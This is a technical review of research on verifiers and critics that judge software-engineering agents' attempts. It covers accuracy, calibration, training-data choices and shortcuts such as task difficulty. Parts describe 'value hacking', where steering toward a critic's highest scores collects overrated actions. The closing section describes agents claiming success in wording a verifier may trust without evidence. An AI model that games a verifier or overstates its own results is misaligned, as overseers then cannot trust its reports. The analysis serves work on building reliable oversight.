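On the held-out issues, accuracy was 57% for the original model, 66% after fine-tuning and 78% after reinforcement learning. A program that always answered YES would score 66%, the same as the fine-tuned model, because 28,741 of the 43,445 test trajectories are successes.

The original model behaved much like a program that always answers YES. It answered NO only 68 times and correctly labelled 51 of the 14,704 failures. It scored below that program's 66% because many of its answers contained no readable verdict and counted as errors. Without those answers, its accuracy is also 66%.

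Fine-tuning therefore changed the model much more than one would guess from its accuracy. The share of failures it recognised rose from almost none to 62%, while the share of successes it recognised fell from 85% to 67%. Reinforcement learning brought the share for successes back to 85% but raised the share for failures only to 64%, so the final model still accepts 36% of failures. Of the 5,404 additional correct verdicts at this stage, 5,159 were on successes, so reinforcement learning mostly stopped the verifier from rejecting good work.

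Results also vary by task source. The table gives Hu and Chong's figures and an always-YES baseline calculated from their counts. The last two columns are for the final model.

| Source of test tasks | Always YES | Fine-tuned | After RL | Successes recognised | Failures recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 68% | 52% | 62% | 67% | 52% |
| SWE-rebench | 65% | 71% | 78% | 79% | 77% |
| SWE-smith | 66% | 66% | 82% | 92% | 61% |
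| All | 66% | 66% | 78% | 85% | 64% |

On R2E-Gym tasks, the final model does worse than always answering YES, and it detects failures barely better than chance. Hu and Chong suggest that this may be because there is less R2E-Gym data. Label errors could also be responsible, since they lower the measured accuracy of even a perfect verifier. Accuracy is highest on SWE-smith, but the model detects failures much better on the real issues in SWE-rebench.

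The average of the two recognition rates is a fairer summary than accuracy, because a verifier that always gives the same answer or guesses at random would average 50%. SWE-Critix's final model averages 75%. For a verifier that only answers yes or no, this average equals the AUC when ties count as half, so the model's verdicts have an AUC of 0.75.

On the test set, 82% of the attempts that the final model approved were successes, but this share depends on how often the agent succeeds. Consider an agent that succeeds on only 20% of its attempts, and assume the verifier recognises successes and failures at the same rates as on the test set. Out of 100 attempts, it would approve 17 of the 20 successes and 29 of the 80 failures, so only 37% of the approved attempts would be successes.

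Hu and Chong split the data by issue, so "unseen" means only that the verifier was not trained on that issue. The corpus has about 51,000 issues from 1,655 projects, an average of 31 per project. Most test issues therefore come from projects that also appear in training. Every trajectory comes from the same agent. The verifier may have learned which projects are difficult or how this agent behaves when it is struggling, and either would raise its test score.

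The verifier could gain accuracy without evaluating the agent's attempt. About three-quarters of the failures in the full corpus are on tasks that the agent never solved. If a verifier can identify those tasks from the issue text, it can correctly reject the attempts. Accuracy on pairs of attempts at the same issue would show how much of the 78% comes from judging the attempt, but Hu and Chong do not report it.

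### New projects, new agents and richer targets

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning*, ran a stricter test, using projects and agents that were new to their verifier, R4P. R4P reads an issue and four candidate patches, writes out its reasoning and labels the patches as correct or incorrect. They trained it on patches that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for SWE-Gym tasks and tested it on 1,340 patches that four other agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. About half of the test patches were correct, and R4P labelled 72.2% of all 1,340 accurately.

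This is much closer to SWE-Critix's result than the headline accuracies of 72% and 78% suggest. SWE-Critix's average recognition rate is 75%, on familiar projects and a familiar agent. A verifier that always gave the same answer would score about 50% on either measure. The test sets differ too much to rank the two verifiers, but R4P's result is better evidence that a verifier's skill can transfer.

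Xu and colleagues trained R4P by reinforcement learning without a teacher, and rewarded it for the share of patches it judged correctly in each group of four. They used groups because a guess about a single patch is right half the time, and then gets the same full reward as sound reasoning. Guesses about four patches are all right only one time in sixteen. Guessing still gets half the reward on average, but the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so good reasoning is easier to tell from luck. Comparing patches also helps the model judge them. If one patch guards against a missing value and another doesn't, the difference points to a possible bug.

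When Xu and colleagues trained on one patch at a time, learning was unstable, and even the best result barely beat fine-tuning without reasoning. Hu and Chong later succeeded with single trajectories, but they began with the teacher's analyses and had far more data. Grouping therefore looks like a good way to make a one-bit reward usable, but not the only one. Its practical drawback is that it needs several candidate patches. R4P also doesn't read the trajectory, so it can't use the test output that the agent collected, but the agent's claims can't mislead it either.

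Developers can also train a verifier to predict more than the pass/fail label. A test run produces a report on every test, and the label is only the last line of that report. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the report before giving the verdict. For the duration bug, the report would list "2h" as the one failure, which gives the model a specific error to learn from. But the model's input includes the tests and the developer's own fix, so it can replace the harness only on tasks that already have both, and it can't judge a fix for a new bug. OpenHands, the project behind the scaffold of that name, later trained a critic to predict 25 labels for aspects of the agent's behaviour as well as the success label.

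### Critics that score unfinished attempts

The verifiers described so far judge an attempt after it has ended. A critic, in the reinforcement learning sense, also scores it along the way by predicting how it will turn out. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev et al., 2025) trained such critics on 80,000 trajectories. At the end of every agent turn, the critic outputs $Q(s_t, a_t)$, an estimate of the final reward if the agent has the history $s_t$, takes the action $a_t$ and then continues as usual. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

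Only the last turn has a label. To get targets for the earlier turns, the researchers used temporal-difference learning, which works backwards from the end and mixes the final result with the critic's own later predictions. In its standard form, the target $G_t$ for a turn before the last is

$$G_t = \gamma\,\bigl[(1-\lambda)\,Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + \lambda\,G_{t+1}\bigr]$$

and the target for the last turn is the test result. The discount $\gamma$ makes a distant success worth slightly less than a near one. The setting $\lambda$ controls the mixture. At $\lambda = 1$ the targets use only the final result, and at $\lambda = 0$ each target before the last is just the critic's prediction for the next turn. Training reduces the squared difference between $Q(s_t, a_t)$ and $G_t$.

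The failed attempt at the duration bug gives a small example. The current predictions in the table are invented, and $\gamma$ is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Turn | Current prediction | Target, λ = 0 | Target, λ = 0.7 | Target, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the function | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Reproduce the bug | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Edit the code | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 |
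| Submit | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the harmless search gets the same target of 0 as the faulty edit, though in a successful attempt it would get a target of 1. These targets average to the right value over many attempts, but they are noisy. With $\lambda = 0$, the failure at first affects only the last turn's target. It affects earlier turns only after repeated training, through predictions that may be wrong. The intermediate setting lowers the targets for late turns most and changes those for early turns less.

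These targets don't show which turn caused the failure, because the single label doesn't contain that information. The 0.7 column would look the same if the mistake had been in the search. A critic can only learn to value individual actions by comparing many attempts in which similar actions led to different results. On the last turn, all three settings give the same target, the execution label. For ranking finished attempts, a temporal-difference critic therefore learns from the same information as a YES/NO verifier, but it also provides a usable score before an attempt ends.

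Zainullina and colleagues used that score to steer an agent. At each turn the agent proposed four actions, and the critic chose which one to carry out. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, this raised the success rate of their Qwen-based agent from 16.2% to 26.8%. Using the critic only to choose among ten finished attempts gave 31.3%, and doing both gave 41.7%. Steering worked less well with a smaller critic, reaching 21.0% with 8 billion parameters instead of 26.8% with 70 billion.

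Steering worked best with $\lambda = 0.7$, ahead of both 0 and 1. That result measures how well the critic chooses actions, which differs slightly from how accurately it predicts outcomes. To examine prediction, Zainullina and colleagues plotted the critic's average score over the course of an attempt. Successful attempts scored slightly higher from the start, when the critic had little information beyond the issue, and the gap widened as the work progressed. The early gap suggests that the critic had learned to estimate how hard a task is.

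The critic was less informative about GPT-4o, which had produced none of the critic's training data. Scores for successful GPT-4o attempts stayed flat through the middle of each attempt. Steering also raised the average scores of attempts that ended in failure. An agent that repeatedly takes the highest-scoring action tends to collect actions that the critic overrates. Zainullina and colleagues call this "value hacking" and expect a robust critic to need several rounds of retraining on the misleading attempts.

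A month before their paper appeared, Wang (2025), in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, described a simpler critic for OpenHands. The target for each turn is $r_t = \gamma r_{t+1}$ with $\gamma = 0.99$, calculated backward from the test result. This is the $\lambda = 1$ case, which doesn't use the critic's own predictions. A turn 50 steps before a success gets a target of $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61, and every turn of a failed attempt gets 0. A score of 0.6 in the middle of an attempt could therefore mean that success is likely but many turns away, or that it is close but doubtful. Using this critic to choose among five attempts raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 60.6% to 66.4%.

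Wang's claim that the rule helps the model learn which actions contributed to the outcome doesn't hold within a single trajectory, because the rule gives a wasted step in a successful attempt nearly the same target as the decisive step next to it.

Both of these critics replace the model's output words with a scoring head, a new final layer that produces one number. *SWE-Lego* (2026) compared the two designs for judging finished attempts, training a YES/NO verifier and a verifier with a scoring head from the same base model on the same 18,000 trajectories, without temporal-difference targets. The agent alone solved 42.2% of tasks. When a verifier chose among sixteen of its attempts, the rate rose to 49.6% with the YES/NO verifier and 46.8% with the scoring head. The two verifiers did about equally well with few attempts to choose from, but the scoring head stopped improving as the number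 grew.

The difference is 14 tasks out of 500. The form of the score doesn't explain it, because the YES/NO formula is also a scoring head. It depends only on $l_{\text{yes}} - l_{\text{no}}$, which is a weighted sum of the model's final internal values. But the weights for the two words already reflect what the model learned about them in its original training, while a new head starts from scratch. *SWE-Lego* offers a similar explanation.

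On the same attempts, Wang's OpenHands critic reached 44.0% and got worse with more candidates, while the one-word verifier from Jain and colleagues reached 47.0% and kept improving. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of temporal-difference learning, because the OpenHands critic also differs from the other verifiers in its training data and scoring head.

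## Controlled experiments on which trajectories to train on

The verifiers in the last comparison differed in both design and training data, so it could not show how much the data mattered. A controlled experiment trains the same model in the same way on different selections of trajectories. Pan and colleagues ran a few for SWE-Gym. Shum and colleagues ran many more for SWE-RM, published in December 2025. They tested each verifier on the two agents introduced earlier, Qwen3-Coder-Flash (51.6% on single attempts) and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max (67.0%).

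Most of the differences in these experiments are small. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so one percentage point is five tasks. When two verifiers choose among the same attempts, their results differ only on tasks where one picks a success and the other a failure. If there are 50 such tasks and the verifiers are equally good, chance alone typically separates them by about seven tasks (the square root of 50), or 1.4 points. Retraining the same verifier would add further variation, but researchers rarely report repeated training runs. Pan and colleagues average over 100 random subsets of the attempts, and Shum and colleagues average over five random runs for pools smaller than 32, but neither average accounts for variation between training runs.

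A gap of one or two points is therefore weak evidence unless it recurs elsewhere. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), a study of methods for predicting whether a program is correct, measures part of the uncertainty by randomly resampling the problems 2,000 times and comparing all the methods on each sample. It resamples whole problems rather than individual attempts because attempts at the same problem are not independent.

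### How many trajectories

Shum and colleagues drew training sets of 500 to 100,000 trajectories from one pool. As the number of candidate attempts grew, verifiers trained on more than 20,000 trajectories generally chose better, while those trained on fewer than 5,000 could get worse. Gains in selection flattened after about 25,000 training trajectories.

A larger pool of attempts can hurt selection because a single failure with a very high score can be chosen over every success. Suppose a verifier scores 2% of failed attempts above every success. A failure then ranks first 4% of the time in a pool of four attempts with two failures, and 28% of the time in a pool of 32 with 16 failures. Shum and colleagues give a similar explanation and add that a larger pool is more likely to include attempts unlike anything in a small training set.

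Calibration improved with more data. The verifier trained on 500 examples had a calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of the verifier trained on 100,000. For comparison, a verifier that gave every attempt a success probability of 1 would have an error of 0.5 on an agent that succeeds half the time. The scores also separated successes from failures more clearly as the training set grew. A developer who only wants to pick the best of several attempts might stop at 25,000 trajectories, but one who needs well-calibrated scores has a reason to use more.

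*SWE-Lego* reports a smaller test with a similar result. Cutting the training set of its YES/NO verifier from 18,000 trajectories to 6,000 lowered the success rate with sixteen attempts per task from 49.6% to 47.6%. The difference is only ten tasks, but the verifier trained on the larger set did better at every number of attempts tested, and its lead grew as attempts were added. The verifier trained on 6,000 trajectories still did slightly better than the one from Jain and colleagues, which reached 47.0%. *SWE-Lego* suggests that better data and a closer match to the agent helped, though a gap of three tasks could be due to chance.

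These experiments do not show whether a verifier needs more tasks or more attempts at each task, because a larger random sample contains more of both.

### Which agent produced them

On-policy trajectories come from the agent that the verifier will judge, and off-policy trajectories come from other agents. On-policy trajectories contain the kinds of mistakes the verifier will need to detect. Off-policy trajectories are often easier to get because several large corpora already exist.

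In SWE-Gym, the off-policy trajectories came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the on-policy ones from the fine-tuned Qwen agent. Pan and colleagues trained verifiers on each kind and on both together, updating all the weights each time. With eight attempts to choose from, the verifier trained on both reached about 27%. The one trained only on off-policy data stalled near 22%, little better than the agent's 20.6% on a single attempt. Pan and colleagues describe the improvement from on-policy data alone as moderate but limited.

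The five-point difference is 25 tasks, too many to attribute to chance in the choice of tasks. But the mixture was also larger, with 2,636 trajectories compared with 886 in the full off-policy set (443 successes and 443 failures). Both sizes are in the range where Shum and colleagues found verifiers unreliable, so the off-policy verifier may have stalled partly because it had too few examples. The training method also mattered on this small dataset, where LoRA gave a 2.6-point gain.

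Shum and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer agents. Their on-policy data came from Flash or Max, whichever the verifier would judge, and their off-policy data from Claude Sonnet 4.| Training data | Flash AUC | Max AUC | Flash ECE | Max ECE | Flash Best@32 | Max Best@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 0.785 | 0.727 | 0.148 | 0.067 | 58.6% | 71.0% |
| Off-policy | 0.778 | 0.728 | 0.113 | 0.145 | 58.2% | 70.6% |
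| Mixed | 0.804 | 0.751 | 0.033 | 0.082 | 59.6% | 70.2% |

Mixing gave the highest AUC on both agents, by about 0.02. Its selection was the best on Flash, by five tasks, but the worst on Max, four tasks behind on-policy data. These selection differences are too small to show which of the three is best. The AUC advantage is more believable because it is about the same size on both agents.

The off-policy verifier trailed the on-policy one by only two tasks on each agent, so off-policy data did not show the weakness it had in SWE-Gym. Claude Sonnet 4 may resemble the Qwen3 agents in how it works more closely than GPT-4o resembled the older Qwen agent, or the larger datasets may have made up for the mismatch. No experiment separates these explanations.

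Training a verifier on attempts by the same agent it will be used with can matter much more in other fields. In robotics, *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* (2026) trained verifiers on one robot controller's attempts and used them to steer another on the same tasks, with all other settings fixed. It found that on-policy data, collected from the controller being steered, was crucial. Verifiers for coding agents may transfer better because coding agents share a written record of commands and test output, which robot controllers lack.

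### Which tasks they came from

Shum and colleagues also varied the task collection, using three of those described earlier singly and in combination.

| Task source | Flash AUC | Max AUC | Flash ECE | Max ECE | Flash Best@32 | Max Best@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 0.814 | 0.774 | 0.076 | 0.048 | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| SWE-smith | 0.781 | 0.736 | 0.033 | 0.039 | 58.4% | 70.0% |
| SWE-Gym | 0.776 | 0.742 | 0.087 | 0.044 | 58.8% | 71.4% |
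| SWE-Gym + SWE-smith | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 60.2% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Gym + SWE-rebench | 0.802 | 0.762 | 0.087 | 0.039 | 61.0% | 71.2% |
| SWE-rebench + SWE-smith | 0.807 | 0.765 | 0.138 | 0.107 | 59.6% | 71.4% |
| All three | 0.807 | 0.766 | 0.067 | 0.033 | 61.2% | 71.8% |

Of the single sources, SWE-rebench gives the best AUC and selection results on both agents. It covers far more projects than SWE-Gym, and its issues come from real users, unlike SWE-smith's bugs. Combining SWE-Gym with SWE-smith raised AUC by about 0.03 over either one alone, nearly to the level of SWE-rebench. But adding either of them to SWE-rebench lowered AUC slightly, so variety seems to help only when the starting collection is weak.

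Shum and colleagues chose a mixture of SWE-rebench, SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, drawn mainly from SWE-rebench, and say that including the other two improves calibration. The table supports this only in part. Adding only SWE-smith to SWE-rebench roughly doubled the calibration error on both agents, even though training on SWE-smith alone gave a low error. Among the mixtures that include SWE-rebench, only the one with all three sources gave better calibration than SWE-rebench alone on both agents.

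The mixed-agent verifier in the previous table, whose data came from SWE-rebench, appears to use nearly the same recipe as the SWE-rebench verifier in this one. Their selection results differ by 1.6 points, or eight tasks, on each agent, and their calibration errors on Flash are 0.033 and 0.076. The amount or mixture of data may have differed, but a gap this large between such similar recipes suggests that the smaller gaps may not mean much.

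### The balance of successes and failures

Agents often fail more than they succeed, so someone building a training set has to decide how many failures to keep. Shum and colleagues kept the total number of trajectories fixed and varied the ratio of successes to failures.

| Successes : failures | Flash AUC | Max AUC | Flash ECE | Max ECE | Flash Best@32 | Max Best@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
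| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

The 2:1 ratio is best in every column except selection on Max, where 1:4 is ahead by four tasks. On Flash, 2:1 leads 1:4 by only two tasks. The advantage of 2:1 is clearest in calibration. Shum and colleagues also preferred it because it uses all the scarce successes and needs fewer failures. They had too few successes to try anything above 2:1, and Hu and Chong plan to test 4:1.

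The calibration column has a likely explanation in the agents' base rates, meaning how often each one succeeds. Let $\pi_t$ be the share of successes in the training set and $\pi$ the share among the attempts the verifier will judge. Let $\Lambda$ be the strength of the evidence in one trajectory: how many times more likely that evidence is in a success than in a failure. By Bayes' rule, the odds of success are the base-rate odds multiplied by $\Lambda$. A verifier that has learned its training set well gives a score $s$ where

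$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \Lambda \times \frac{\pi_t}{1-\pi_t}$$

The true chance $p$ for an attempt by the new agent follows the same rule with $\pi$ in place of $\pi_t$. Dividing one equation by the other removes $\Lambda$:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_t/(1-\pi_t)}$$

For balanced training data, $\pi_t/(1-\pi_t)$ is 1, and the formula becomes the earlier correction of SWE-Gym's scores. If one attempt in five succeeds, a score of 0.8 means even odds (4 × 1/4 = 1), or a 0.5 chance of success. The formula assumes that the new agent's successes and failures look like those in training and differ only in their proportions.

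The rule also limits how much calibration error a mismatch in base rates can cause. Let $D$ be the average score of successes minus the average score of failures. On its own training mixture, a calibrated verifier has an average score of $\pi_t$. On the new agent its average score is $\pi_t + (\pi - \pi_t)D$, while the success rate is $\pi$. Every score errs in the same direction, so the calibration error equals the gap between these two averages:

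$$\text{ECE} = |\pi - \pi_t|\,(1 - D)$$

Since $D$ is between 0 and 1, the error can't exceed the difference between the two success rates. The table compares that limit with the measured errors.

| Successes : failures | Flash, limit | Flash, measured | Max, limit | Max, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.15 | 0.080 | 0.00 | 0.121 |
| 1:1 | 0.02 | 0.132 | 0.17 | 0.157 |
| 1:2 | 0.18 | 0.235 | 0.34 | 0.371 |
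| 1:4 | 0.32 | 0.185 | 0.47 | 0.299 |
| 1:8 | 0.40 | 0.349 | 0.56 | 0.541 |

Base rates explain the broad pattern. The error is largest at 1:8. In the three rows where failures outnumber successes, the error is larger for Max, which succeeds more often.

The 1:4 row doesn't fit the base-rate explanation well, because its limit is much higher than that of the 1:2 row but its measured error is lower on both agents. Base rates also can't explain errors of 0.13 for Flash at 1:1 and 0.12 for Max at 2:1, where the training mixture nearly matches the agent's base rate, so something else must contribute about 0.1. The error on Flash still ranged from 0.033 to 0.148 in the experiments on source agents and task collections, for which Shum and colleagues adopted 2:1 as the default. They do not discuss base rates in this way, so the explanation is an inference from their figures, and it accounts for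 only part of the effect.

If base rates are the main cause, a developer who roughly knows the agent's success rate can correct the scores with the formula instead of retraining. The correction never changes the order of the scores, so changing the training ratio should not by itself affect AUC or selection. It could still affect them indirectly in this experiment, because a 1:8 set of fixed size contains few successes to learn from. However, the selection results show no steady trend. The 1:4 verifier beats the verifiers trained at the neighbouring ratios on each agent, which may only mean that its training run turned out well.

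Shum and colleagues found a much larger difference between two early verifiers, A and B, each trained on 20,000 trajectories. They improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but A's AUC was higher by 0.095 and its calibration error was about a third of B's. A used a 2:1 ratio, several agents and several task sources. B used a 1:4 ratio, off-policy data and only SWE-rebench. In the experiments on Max that varied one choice at a time, A's first two choices raised AUC by about 0.013 and 0.023, while using SWE-rebench alone was slightly better than using several sources. Together these effects account for less than half the gap, so either the choices reinforce one another or the two training runs also differed by chance. The two verifiers also behaved very differently as rewards, but this comparison can't show which choice was responsible.

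### Learning the task instead of the attempt

A training set can have equal numbers of successes and failures overall but still be unbalanced within individual tasks, because easy tasks supply most of the successes and hard tasks supply most of the failures. A verifier can then predict many labels from the issue text without examining the agent's work.

A pair of real tasks illustrates how far this can go. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues describe two issues from Django, a Python web framework. The same agent attempted each of them ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a verifier gives every attempt at the easy task 0.9 and every attempt at the hard task 0.1. With ten successes and ten failures there are 100 pairs to compare:

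| Success from | Failure from | Pairs | Verifier's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 9 × 9 = 81 | Correct |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tied |
| Hard task | Hard task | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tied |
| Hard task | Easy task | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong |

Ties count as half, so the pooled AUC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within each task, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5. The verifier scores well on the pooled measure but can't help anyone choose between two attempts at the same task.

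In general, if a fraction $w$ of the success-failure pairs come from the same task, then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = w\,\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{between}}$$

In the Django example $w$ is 0.18, but it is tiny in large corpora. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated a value of 0.0034% for Nebius's 67,074 trajectories. When every task has the same number of attempts, $w$ is at most one divided by the number of tasks. In Shum and colleagues' tests on 500 tasks, at least 99.8% of the pairs behind each AUC therefore compare attempts at different tasks. This explains how the mixed-agent verifier could have the best AUC on Max but be the worst at selection.

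*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) derives the same formula for mathematical reasoning and notes that with only one attempt per problem, $w$ is zero and the pooled AUC contains no comparisons within a problem. Across 192,000 solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a score based only on how often the other attempts at a problem succeeded had a pooled AUC of 0.873. Bulut also reconstructed a published method that predicts success from a model's internal values after its first four tokens. Its pooled AUC was 0.849, but its AUC within problems was 0.496, no better than guessing.

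Existing predictors for coding agents have the same weakness. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested EarlyEval, a released system that predicts failure during a run, on the Nebius corpus. Before the agent had done anything, EarlyEval's pooled AUC was as high as 0.72, but its within-task AUC was exactly 0.5. By the end of the run, its pooled AUC reached 0.77, while its within-task AUC stayed below 0.58.

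Results were better for weaker agents. On an older corpus of attempts by Llama 3 models, the researchers' own predictor reached a within-task AUC of 0.65 after 20 turns. Across 17 agents on another benchmark, the within-task AUC was 0.83 for the weakest agent and below 0.5 for the two strongest.

These predictors are much simpler than a fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter verifier, and most were designed for unfinished runs. SWE-RM must have learned something about the attempts themselves, because it raised Flash's success rate by about ten points, and a score based only on the task would not have raised it at all. But Shum and colleagues report no within-task AUC, so it is unknown how much of SWE-RM's AUC comes from task difficulty.

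Mixing source agents creates a second shortcut. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) studied seven models that had each attempted the SWE-bench Verified tasks once. When one model succeeded on a task and another failed, ranking the two by overall success rate alone was correct 72% of the time. Predictors that read the first 20 steps were right about 60% of the time. When the weaker model had succeeded and the stronger had failed, these predictors were right only 42% of the time, as one would expect if they had partly learned to recognise the stronger model.

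In SWE-Gym's off-policy data, which model produced a trajectory helps predict whether it succeeded. On the same 230 tasks and with the same settings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 29.1% and GPT-4o solved 8.3%. A verifier could learn to treat Claude's style of working as evidence of success, which is useless when every candidate comes from one agent. Pan and colleagues drew equal numbers of successes and failures from each of the on-policy and off-policy sets, so a verifier gains nothing by telling the two sets apart, though it could still gain by telling Claude's trajectories from GPT-4o's.

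### Caps and matched pairs

One remedy is to limit how many successes each task contributes. Pan and colleagues introduced a per-task cap while training an agent in MoatlessTools, a scaffold with a fixed workflow. Their 7-billion-parameter model's 172 successful attempts came from 36 tasks. Their counts at different caps imply that 20 of these tasks accounted for 150 of the successes. The table shows how agents trained on the capped sets performed on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite.

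| Successes allowed per task | Training trajectories | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 7.0% |
| 1 | 36 | 9.0% |
| 2 | 62 | 9.7% |
| 3 | 82 | 7.7% |
| No cap | 172 | 9.3% |

Pan and colleagues chose a cap of two. It beat the uncapped set by about one task, which is negligible evidence of better performance, though training on 62 trajectories is faster than training on 172. They then used the same cap to train verifiers, with an equal number of failures, but did not compare them with verifiers trained without a cap. When these verifiers chose among eight attempts, success rates rose from 10% to 13.3% for the 7-billion-parameter agent and from 19.7% to 26.3% for the 32-billion-parameter one.

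A cap weakens the difficulty shortcut without removing it. In the Django example, a cap of two leaves two successes on the easy task and one on the hard task. If three of the ten failures were drawn at random to balance them, on average 2.7 would come from the hard task. The success share would fall from 90% to about 87% on the easy task and rise from 10% to about 27% on the hard task, so the issue text would still predict the label fairly well.

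Training on one success and one failure from each task prevents the verifier from predicting the label from the issue alone, because every issue appears once with each label. Hu and Chong did this when fine-tuning SWE-Critix, but not during its reinforcement learning.

Training can also compare the two attempts directly. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), which predicts failure while an agent is still working, uses pairs of this kind in its training. If $z_+$ and $z_-$ are the scores of the successful and failed attempts, the standard loss for such pairs is

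$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_+ - z_-)}}$$

A score that depends only on the task makes $z_+$ and $z_-$ equal, so the loss stays at $\log 2$, the value for a coin flip. The model can lower the loss only by finding a difference between the attempts. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* also matches the two attempts by how far each had progressed, so the model can't rely on one record covering more of the run.

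Pairing has three limitations:

- **It discards data.** Only tasks with both outcomes can supply a pair. In the Nebius corpus that is 27.6% of the tasks, and the share is probably lower when each task has fewer attempts.
- **It can't supply missing evidence.** Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a predictor directly on same-task comparisons for the Llama corpus, and its within-task AUC after five turns was still only 0.547.
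- **Its scores ignore difficulty.** This is harmless when choosing among attempts at one task, but misleading if someone reads the score as a probability. The base-rate formula gives the correction, with the agent's success rate on that task as $\pi$. On the two Django tasks, a score of 0.8 would mean a 97% chance of success on the easy one and 31% on the hard one.

### Long and unfinished attempts

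Most teams also filter trajectories by length, often because long ones do not fit in the verifier's context window. In SWE-Gym, a limit of 32,000 tokens removed 48 of the 491 successful trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude. The same limit excludes between 10% and 25% of their failed trajectories, judging by the published distribution of lengths.

Very short length is a stronger sign of failure. At least a quarter of the SWE-Gym failures had no more than nine messages, while the shortest success had 13. Rejecting every attempt with fewer than ten messages would therefore remove those failures without losing any successes. At the other extreme, at least 5% of the failures had 101 messages, the maximum in the data, which suggests that the agent ran out of turns. *SWE-Lego* found a similar pattern, with the highest success rates at intermediate lengths.

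If very short and very long attempts stay in the training set, a verifier can lower its loss by learning that they usually fail, which doesn't help with the harder choice between two finished patches. Removing them focuses training on that choice, but the verifier then isn't trained on long debugging sessions that eventually succeed or on loops that never end.

Shum and colleagues filtered more than 400,000 trajectories down to about 100,000. They removed incomplete attempts and bad tool calls, and dropped every task that no agent had solved, mainly because such tasks often have unfair tests or vague descriptions. Dropping them also weakens the difficulty shortcut, since every attempt at an unsolved task is labeled a failure. But the verifier may then be overconfident on tasks that are too hard for the agent.

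Length limits matter even more when the verifier is in use, because an attempt that is too long for the verifier gets no score and can't be chosen. Shum and colleagues measured this effect with 32 attempts per task. Judging by the success rates, the agent was probably Max.

| Context window | Attempts scored | Best@32 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
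| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

With the two smallest context windows, selection did about as well as a single attempt, which solved 67.0% of tasks. Going from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens added 5.6 points, or 28 tasks, more than any change of source agent, task collection or class balance in SWE-RM. The last increase in window size came with seven more solved tasks, although it made only another 0.5% of attempts scorable, about 80 out of 16,000. That gain is harder to explain, and some of it probably comes from differences in training or from chance.

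Neither Pan and colleagues nor Shum and colleagues compare verifiers trained with and without unfinished attempts, so the effect of removing those attempts is unmeasured. A developer who removes them from the training set can avoid most of the risk by also filtering them out when using the verifier.

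## Tests of whether a verifier judges the work or the agent's account of it

However well trajectories are selected, they still contain the agent's comments on its own work, between the commands and their output. A verifier can use those comments as a shortcut, just as it can use task difficulty or a source agent's style. A claim-style signal is wording in which the agent asserts or implies that it has succeeded, as distinct from evidence that it has. Examples include "The fix works" and a list of finished steps that ends with "edge cases handled".

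### How correct labels can teach a verifier to rely on claims

An execution label shows whether a trajectory succeeded but not why, so a verifier can lower its training loss by using any wording that correlates with success in the corpus, even if every label is correct.

Suppose that 95% of the successes in a balanced corpus end with a claim of success, and so do 60% of the failures. By Bayes' rule,

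$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{claim}) = \frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.60} = 0.61$$

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{no claim}) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.40} = 0.11$$

A verifier that checks only whether the agent makes a claim, and outputs 0.61 if it does and 0.11 if it doesn't, has an average loss of 0.60, compared with 0.69 for one that always outputs 0.5. The claim alone gives an AUC of 0.675.

The claim is evidence of success on this corpus, so it is reasonable for the verifier to use it, but this can cause errors on an agent that behaves differently. If a new agent ends every attempt with a claim, the claim carries no information, but the verifier still outputs 0.61 each time. If half of that agent's attempts succeed, every score is too high by 0.11 and the verifier can't rank the attempts.

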